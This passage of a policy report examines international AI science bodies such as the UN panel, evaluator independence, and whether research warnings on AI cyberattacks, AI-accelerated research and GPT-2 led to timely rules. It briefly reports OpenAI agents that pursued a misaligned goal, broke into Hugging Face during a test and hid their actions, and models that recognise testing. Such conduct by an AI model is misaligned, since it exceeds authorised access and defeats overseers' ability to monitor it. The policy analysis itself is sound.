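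Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the industry reviewers. They can correct mistakes that nobody else would notice, but they can also press for gentler wording. Publishing all the comments with the writers' replies, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does, would let readers distinguish corrections from requests for gentler wording.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

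In August 2025, the UN General Assembly used one resolution to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss it. According to the UN's *FAQ*, the panel presents a report to the Dialogue each year and may publish briefs in between, but neither body can regulate. A finding therefore has to pass from the panel to the Dialogue and then to a national government before it can become a rule.

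The Secretary-General chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 applicants, with no more than two from any country. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 over the objection of the United States. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair the panel. Governments have already begun to argue about its independence. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine objected to a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia.

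Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* compares the panel with the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity. In those two bodies, governments help choose the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries, while scientists assess the evidence. Governments find it hard to dismiss a summary they have approved, but the process is slow, and each cycle of IPCC reports takes six to seven years. Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, and recounts that the bloc wanted governments to have more say over the new panel, but richer countries refused any channel for government influence. Governments also could not agree on detailed procedures, so the panel has to write its own.

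The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a compromise: a separate advisory council would review the annual report and add footnotes. These could show readers a government's objection while leaving the scientists' wording unchanged.

The panel published its first report, the UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), on 1 July, about three months after its first meeting. The report covers present and future harms together, including deepfakes, effects on mental health and jobs, poor service in some languages, and loss of control. The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument and found that their effectiveness is rarely measured. It also lists questions it can't yet answer with confidence, including how much AI raises the risk of a deliberate pandemic.

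The speed is an advantage. The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI agents can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length grows by a factor of 3.3 to 8 in a year, so even an annual report is badly out of date before the next one appears.

The panel's mandate doesn't allow it to urge governments to act, but Secretary-General António Guterres did so at the launch, telling them "Do not wait" (UN, 2026). The following week more than 3,000 people, including delegations from 163 countries, attended the first Dialogue in Geneva. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists the main themes as unequal access, national capacity, human rights, children and cooperation. Safety was one of four subjects on the programme (UN, 2026). The Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027, when the panel will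 present its next report. So far the Dialogue has given most governments a way to learn about the evidence, and nobody can yet point to a rule that came from it.

On 21 September the panel published its first brief, on the Hugging Face breach, two months after OpenAI disclosed the breach. According to the UN's summary, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel found that the agents had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that let them. It drew an immediate lesson, that OpenAI had overlooked basic security practices, and a more worrying one, that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat uncertainty as evidence of safety. The brief separates these claims, as the Red Book recommended. Bengio said that the three conditions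 had met "in a real system, not a laboratory". The agents did break into a real company, but they did so during a test that OpenAI was running.

As Oweke notes, such briefs get less scientific review than the annual reports. The panel also released this one unedited. These drawbacks seem acceptable because governments get the evidence while they are still deciding how to respond.

The two international bodies have separate origins but are not fully independent of each other. Bengio leads both, and two other members of the UN panel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to the 2026 safety report. The UN panel also cites that report when it describes the evidence dilemma. A government that gets the same conclusion from both should not count it as two independent confirmations.

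### How independent is the UN panel?

In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026), Tucker, Dignum and colleagues accept that the report has strengths but argue that readers can't tell how the panel reached its conclusions. Forty experts from different fields must have disagreed about something, yet the report presents a broad consensus with little sign of where they differed. It also doesn't explain why frontier AI and catastrophic risk get more attention than the harms of existing systems. Dignum isn't hostile to the idea of the panel, since she sat on the UN advisory body that first proposed it.

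Tucker and colleagues also complain about the panel's funding and how it handles members' interests. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder whose wealth comes from technology, supported the panel's work, but the report doesn't give amounts or conditions. Members must declare their interests to the UN, and Tucker and colleagues want those declarations made public, as they are at the European Medicines Agency. They also want donors to pay into a common pool, a standing committee to decide when a member should step aside, and a stricter separation between the scientists and the UN office that runs the secretariat. The UN says that the secretariat doesn't direct the scientific work and that nobody at the UN approves the findings.

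By Oweke's count, four of the UN panel's 40 members have their main job at big American technology companies. They include a research director at Google DeepMind and a scientist at Microsoft, according to Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026). In September, Ahmed reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (2026) that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest after an investigation into the panel's links with donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. A link to a donor doesn't show that anyone changed a finding, and the panel's brief was critical of OpenAI. Publishing members' declarations of interest would let readers judge whether these links affected the panel's work.

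### What carries over to AI

The precedents support keeping scientists inside a regulator more than removing them. The NRC needed its own researchers to check reactor companies' calculations, and NIH could revise its guidelines quickly because it understood the experiments. The nanotechnology centre had no comparable way to change a rule. Fear of punishment justifies a protected channel for reports, as in aviation, but an agency can have such a channel and still do research. Publishing an assessment before the decision removes much of the remaining risk that officials will slant it.

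The strongest case is for separating regulation from promotion, which governments have mostly not done for AI. The department that houses AISI also works to expand the British AI industry. CAISI tests models and also resists foreign rules that burden American companies. The European Commission's AI Office supervises developers and also has units that encourage AI innovation. None of this proves that any of them has suppressed a finding, but the AEC's history suggests that the conflict between regulation and promotion deserves more attention than the one between research and enforcement.

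AI also differs from the earlier technologies in ways that weaken the comparison. Most university biologists needed NIH's money, so it could enforce its guidelines by threatening to withhold grants. The US government owned the laboratories where much early nuclear research took place. The leading AI developers need neither public grants nor public laboratories. Suleyman and Bremmer wrote in 2023 that the companies "alone understand (most of) what they are creating", and concluded that companies should also take part in making the rules. The companies' expertise is a good reason to consult them, but it doesn't entitle them to decide. Suleyman also had an obvious interest in the question.

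Unlike a chemical, an AI model may change soon after scientists test it, because developers update their models constantly. Some models can also now recognise when they are being tested. An assessment that took as long as the EPA's work on formaldehyde would describe a product that had disappeared years earlier. This favours researchers who work close to the developers, even though closeness makes it harder for them to stay independent.

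### Independence from the companies

The panel estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15%. Companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Most governments can't examine a frontier model without help, and companies carry out many of the safety assessments themselves, as UN News (2026) points out. Tucker and colleagues add that the panel criticises this practice while relying on developers' benchmark scores for its own claims. Governments can reduce their dependence on developers by funding research, controlling how auditors get paid and protecting outsiders who test models without permission.

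Public funding lets researchers publish unfavorable findings without losing a client. It can pay for salaries and for the computing power to study open-weight models in detail. California's SB 53, for example, set up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. But funding doesn't give researchers access to a model that a company refuses to share, and a government can cut the budget of an institute whose findings embarrass it. Fees are one way to reduce that budget risk. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission collects most of its budget from the companies it regulates, which must pay even though they can't choose their inspector.

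Paid auditors can examine models more closely because companies give them access, but the company usually picks the auditor. The best evidence on this problem comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, who published the results in 2013, compared the normal system with one in which auditors were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a common fund and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less.

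The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. It still suggests that Anthropic's draft bill should do more than stop evaluators' fees from depending on results, because an evaluator would still want next year's contract. Assigning evaluators from a common pool would remove that reason to be lenient. The experiment's repeat measurements would be harder to copy, because a second team can check smoke from a chimney more easily than a judgement that a model is safe. There are also few qualified AI evaluators to assign.

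Outside researchers can work without a contract but may need legal protection. Companies' terms of service often forbid the probing that reveals dangerous flaws, and a company can close the account of anyone who tries it. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour", in which developers would promise not to sue or suspend people who test models in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. The same year the US government declined to exempt research on AI bias and similar problems from a copyright law that restricts breaking digital locks. It reasoned partly that other obstacles, such as suspended accounts, were hindering researchers, rather than the law itself.

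A safe harbour costs the public almost nothing and allows testing by people whom no regulator would think to hire, including specialists in languages that companies rarely test. Governments would have to define good faith carefully, since a criminal looking for a jailbreak may claim to be a researcher. More seriously, outsiders can test only the models they can access, which excludes the unreleased ones involved in the Hugging Face breach. The EU's Digital Services Act goes further for social media by letting approved researchers demand internal data from the largest platforms. A similar right for AI could cover records of past tests and incidents, which researchers could study without running a dangerous model.

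## Have research warnings changed rules in time?

A warning about a future hazard helps a government only if a rule follows before the harm occurs. Three well-documented cases help test whether rules come in time: AI-driven cyberattacks, AI that speeds up AI research, and GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI held back in 2019 for fear of misuse, little of which occurred. The biological-weapons case moved faster than all three, going from a classroom exercise to a state law in under three years.

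The dates in the table depend on some judgement. "First warning" means the first prominent warning, a capability counts as measured once somebody has published a result, and a rule is any binding duty that covers the hazard, even weakly.

| | AI-driven cyberattack | AI speeding up AI research | Machine-written disinformation (GPT-2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | February 2018 | 1965 | February 2019 |
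| First measured capability | April 2025 for an expert-level task, April 2026 for a whole network | August 2026 by Anthropic, November 2026 by outsiders | August 2019 |
| First harm | September 2025 | None known | None known from GPT-2 by its full release |
| First rule | October 2023 in the US, revoked January 2025; August 2025 in the EU | August 2025 in the EU | January 2023 in China |
| Warning to first rule | 5 years 8 months | 60 years | 3 years 11 months |

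A document in which rule-makers cite the research is better evidence that a warning caused a rule than the order of events is. A rule can follow a warning without being caused by it.

### AI-driven cyberattack

In February 2018, 26 researchers from universities, think tanks and OpenAI published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They looked about five years ahead and expected AI to make cyberattacks cheaper and more common by doing work that had needed skilled people. Their first recommendation was that policymakers work closely with technical researchers.

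President Biden's 2023 order was the first binding response. It required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, and its definition of those models referred to offensive cyber operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU's duties for models with systemic risk began that August, and in September Anthropic detected a spying campaign that used its own model. Humans set the objectives and the AI system handled the mechanics, according to Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*. Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-backed group, which had targeted about thirty organisations and broken into a few.

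The EU's rule took effect about a month before the first known harm of this kind, but the Commission could not enforce it until 11 months after that harm.

AISI had begun measuring the hazard well before the spies' attack. In February 2025, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) described how the institute was already replacing simple hacking puzzles with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. No model completed a range until April 2026, seven months after Anthropic caught the spies. This is probably because a range measures what a model can do alone, while the spies' model had people directing it. A government that waited for a model to complete a range unaided would have acted too late.

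The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported the April result in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Taking over the network, called The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22, against 16 for the next best model. The network was small and weakly defended, nobody was guarding it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended target.

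AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-defence agency, reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted weakness. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but its two successors solved the range in every completed run.

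| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

OpenAI released these two models about ten weeks apart, and in that time the cost of a successful attack fell by about 60%. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

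The test was still easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) concludes that the result doesn't show a user of the public version could break into a real company.

The security company Irregular had examined GPT-6 Astra in September and judged that it could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, a limit that AISI's test did not find. The two evaluators used different targets and may mean different things by "hardened", so a rule based on such results would have to specify the target as well as the score.

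Governments took several steps in 2026 while these results were coming in.

| 2026 | Tests and incidents | Government steps |
|---|---|---|
| March and April | Mythos Preview finishes AISI's small network | AISI and the NCSC publish advice for defenders |
| June | | The US asks for early access to models and puts export controls on two of Anthropic's |
| July | OpenAI discloses that its agents broke into Hugging Face | |
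| August | OpenAI cannot rule out "critical" cyber ability in Astra | The EU can now enforce its duties |
| September and October | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | California's governor orders work on stronger rules; the EU sends formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| November and December | GPT-6.2 Astra solves AISI's hardest network | The NCSC tells organisations to reassess their defences; members of Congress publish two bills |

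Only some of these steps have a documented link to research. The clearest link is in the UK, where *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a government case study from June, cites AISI's evaluations to explain why officials are trying out frontier models in the government's own cyber defence. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that AISI and the NCSC had also published their joint advice on 30 March, which was about a week before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In this case research reached the people who needed it early, but it led only to a trial programme and advice that companies were not required to follow.

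In the EU, the link between research warnings and rules is indirect. The AI Act's preamble attributes its list of hazards, including offensive cyber abilities, to "international approaches". The wording closely follows a voluntary code that the G7 governments agreed in October 2023. Researchers had been describing the same hazards for years, but the legislators cited no particular study.

The American case is harder to judge. Anthropic's announcement of what Mythos could do, which was based on tests, seems to have changed minds in Washington. But the government published no test results with its June export controls, so nobody outside the government can show which finding, if any, led to them.

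Everyone except the developers learned of the results late. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI put it on sale within days, and AISI's results appeared about two weeks later. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra in early September, nearly three months before the public learned how it did on Zero Energy. OpenAI did have a warning of its own, since it had said in August that it could not rule out a "critical" level of cyber ability in Astra. It defines that level partly as the ability to carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

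Defenders may not have long to use the information. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports a finding by the AI Security Institute (AISI) that open models trail closed ones in cyber ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. If that gap held, an open model could match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that the gap doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps.

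### AI that speeds up AI research

The statistician I. J. Good warned in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". For most of the next sixty years, researchers had no way to measure this hazard. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, has since described it in practical terms. Its *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict many years of progress in a few months once AI agents can do the research.

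Early measurements did not support the alarm. In a randomised trial that METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. That result made METR suspicious of surveys. When Anthropic published a report that relied partly on a staff survey to argue that the risk from automated research was low, METR (2026) replied in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the survey's small sample and framing, and said Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might speed up research before automating all of it.

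Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this hazard at the point where AI's help doubles the pace at which capabilities improve. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI below that level. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the estimate in the private version was less certain, with a central value just below a factor of two and a higher true figure described as "plausible". METR calculated from the numbers in that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

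METR spent 11 weeks on its own assessment. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff examined internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, so the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one. The overall estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

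The range is too wide for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to mean anything. A threshold on such an uncertain quantity leaves the company a lot of discretion in deciding when it has crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November, almost four months later.

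Anthropic did so in a document for investors when it was about to sell shares to the public. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes an amended prospectus in which the company first said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the next amendment, it said that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, in the safety document for its newest model, it had said that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. American law penalises companies that mislead investors, so an old rule about selling shares may have done as much as any AI law to get the company to make a plain public statement.

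The public still can't check METR's conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff found most informative. Anthropic said the information could accelerate other AI developers. That is a fair reason, because publishing ways to speed up research would worsen the hazard, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets. METR could say what kind of evidence was missing and how far its findings depended on it. A legislator who wants to limit the pace of development has to trust METR, unless a regulator with powers like the EU AI Office's asks to see the redacted evidence.

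Anthropic's chief executive did respond to the acceleration. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, he gave faster AI progress since about the summer as his first reason for wanting to slow down. On 30 November he disclosed that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company wanted time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and no incident prompted the decision. The passage mentions neither METR's assessment nor the threshold. Research on the hazard shaped Amodei's general argument for slowing down, but nothing he wrote shows that it caused this delay.

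As Amodei says, six weeks is a long time in the industry, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But it may delay dangerous capabilities very little. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a model-based estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The median delay is two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this slightly underestimates the effect.

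The group expects more from another of Amodei's measures. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Lifland's median forecast is that keeping this up throughout the period of fastest progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI able to do nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Under the same forecasting model, that would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

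These figures come from one group's model and have wide ranges. The group also wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, so it was unlikely to see much value in a six-week delay. The length of the delay also doesn't reflect how Anthropic uses the time. One reader who replied to StanislavKrym noted that the company was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety, which could matter more than the delay itself. Even so, a government can't rely on voluntary delays of this size to give it time to legislate.

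No rule in force limits how fast AI may speed up AI research. The EU and California only require companies to assess or report related risks, and the SAFE AI Act, which would allow such limits, is still a draft. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for a law that would set a speed limit, require testing and place evaluators inside the companies.

### GPT-2, a warning that came too early

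OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model could continue almost any passage a user gave it, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. The company published only a small version at first, then larger ones in May and August. On 5 November it released the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

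OpenAI and its partners used the nine months to study the danger. Researchers at Cornell found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news stories credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. When they later scored each size of model for credibility, the full model got 6.91 out of ten and the version OpenAI had released in August got 6.72, so withholding the full model was protecting very little. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output, but considered it too unreliable to use alone.

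The delay did little direct harm. Most outside researchers had to wait up to nine months to study the full model, and two students at Brown University used roughly $50,000 worth of computing time to build their own version. They published it in August, so whatever protection the delay gave lasted about six months. Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, and people who think AI companies exaggerate their products' dangers still bring up the episode. That loss of credibility probably did the most harm, because it made later warnings easier to dismiss.

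The warning was wrong about GPT-2 but less wrong about later models. Five years after it, in May 2024, OpenAI reported that groups in Russia, China, Iran and Israel had used its newer models in covert propaganda, though few had attracted much of an audience.

A law would have been a much worse mistake than a voluntary delay. If a legislature had believed the warning in 2019 and required a licence for any model with 1.5 billion parameters, the rule would now cover models that run on a phone. The first relevant binding rule came from China in January 2023. It regulates content, requiring providers to label synthetic text, images and sound that could mislead the public. The rule doesn't mention GPT-2, and the spread of faked video is a more likely cause than the warning.

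The episode also shows that a warning needs specific evidence to be persuasive. In 2019 outsiders had only a few samples of text and OpenAI's own claims. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, a government institute published how many steps of an attack the model had completed and under what conditions, so sceptics had specific results to dispute. OpenAI had suggested in 2019 that governments measure progress in AI capabilities more systematically, but the UK did not set up an institute to do that until 2023.

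### How good were the forecasts?

A government that starts writing a rule today has to guess what AI will be able to do when the rule takes effect. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that readers who took their "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have done well.

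| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd's own estimate for FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd's own estimate for LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters on the length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
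| Superforecasters on yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers on AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Most forecasters on growth and jobs | No large effect yet | No large effect yet |

Todd's collection is not a random sample. It includes his own predictions and relies heavily on benchmarks, which companies try hard to beat. It also covers a single period of rapid progress, and forecasters who have adjusted to that pace could be too optimistic next time. Todd says that by the end of 2025 he had corrected his mistakes and that his forecasts then improved.

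The table shows that forecasters expected AI's abilities to improve much more slowly than they did, but were right about how little AI had changed the economy so far. Hazards therefore differ in how much time they leave for making rules. A model that can break into networks is dangerous as soon as one hostile person has it, but large-scale unemployment would require thousands of firms to reorganise their work. Long lead times for rules are riskier with the first kind of hazard.

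A large enough forecasting error can make a rule late even when officials seemed to have left enough time. Suppose officials expect a capability in three years and start on a rule that takes two. If progress is twice as fast as they assumed, the capability arrives after 18 months, six months before the rule. The acceleration that METR estimates at Anthropic has a similar effect. At double the pace, an 18-month delay before a law takes effect contains as much progress as 36 months did before. Across METR's range, it contains as much as 20 to 52 months did.

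A legislature can protect itself against wrong forecasts by tying duties to test results rather than dates, as if-then commitments do. It can also take AI companies' own forecasts seriously, even though the companies want to impress investors. Todd's evidence suggests that the AI Office would do better to plan around the estimates that the EU's code of practice requires from companies, allowing for some delay, than around forecasts from a panel of generalists.

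### Slow law, visible incidents or exaggerated hazards?

The cyber case only partly supports the view that research gave useful warning and the law was slow. Researchers described the hazard in 2018, and AISI was building realistic tests by early 2025. The EU had a relevant duty on paper before the first known harm, but its regulator could not use that duty for a year. This delay suggests that governments need more legal capacity, but it doesn't show that they have enough science. The 2018 warning was too general to become a rule because it didn't say which models would be dangerous or what a developer should do about them. Tests that could begin to identify the dangerous models arrived only in 2025 and 2026.

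A rival explanation is that governments respond to visible incidents rather than to research. California's governor asked for a wider definition of reportable incidents two months after the Hugging Face breach, and the EU's first formal questions concerned incidents that companies had disclosed. Even researchers reached politicians by discussing incidents. METR lists testimony to the US Senate that autumn by Chris Painter, one of its staff, about incidents involving AI agents.

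But the same incidents would have led to much less without earlier research. The Commission could question OpenAI and Anthropic because a law written two years earlier, before any agent had escaped, named loss of control as a systemic risk. The scientists who helped write the questions had studied the hazard before it made news. In both Brussels and Sacramento, research had largely settled what the rules covered, and the incident determined when officials used or tightened them.

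Washington is an exception to that pattern. It changed course in April 2026 after a company described what a model could do, before any public disaster involving that model. This is the best recent evidence that a measured capability alone can lead a government to act. Because no suitable law was ready, officials fell back on export controls that were never designed for the purpose.

The case of GPT-2 supports the view that the hazards were exaggerated and restraint was right. It also helps that view that AISI switched off the safeguards in its tests, that METR's estimate could be as low as 1.1, and that nobody has yet documented a catastrophe. The view is no longer convincing for AI-driven cyberattack, because spies have used AI against real organisations and models now defeat networks that experts spent months securing. It remains reasonable for AI-driven research, where the acceleration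 is fairly well supported but the harm is still a prediction. That evidence justifies something closer to monitoring and access for inspectors than to a ban.

Three cases can't establish how often warnings come true. Writers remember the hazards that materialised and a few famous false alarms, but most warnings about hazards that never materialised left no record. A government could cheaply start such a record by having its institute publish each warning with a date, a probability and the evidence that would count against it, and score the list every year. AISI's directors sent the prime minister a warning in November without a probability or a date, so nobody will be able to tell in 2029 whether they were right.
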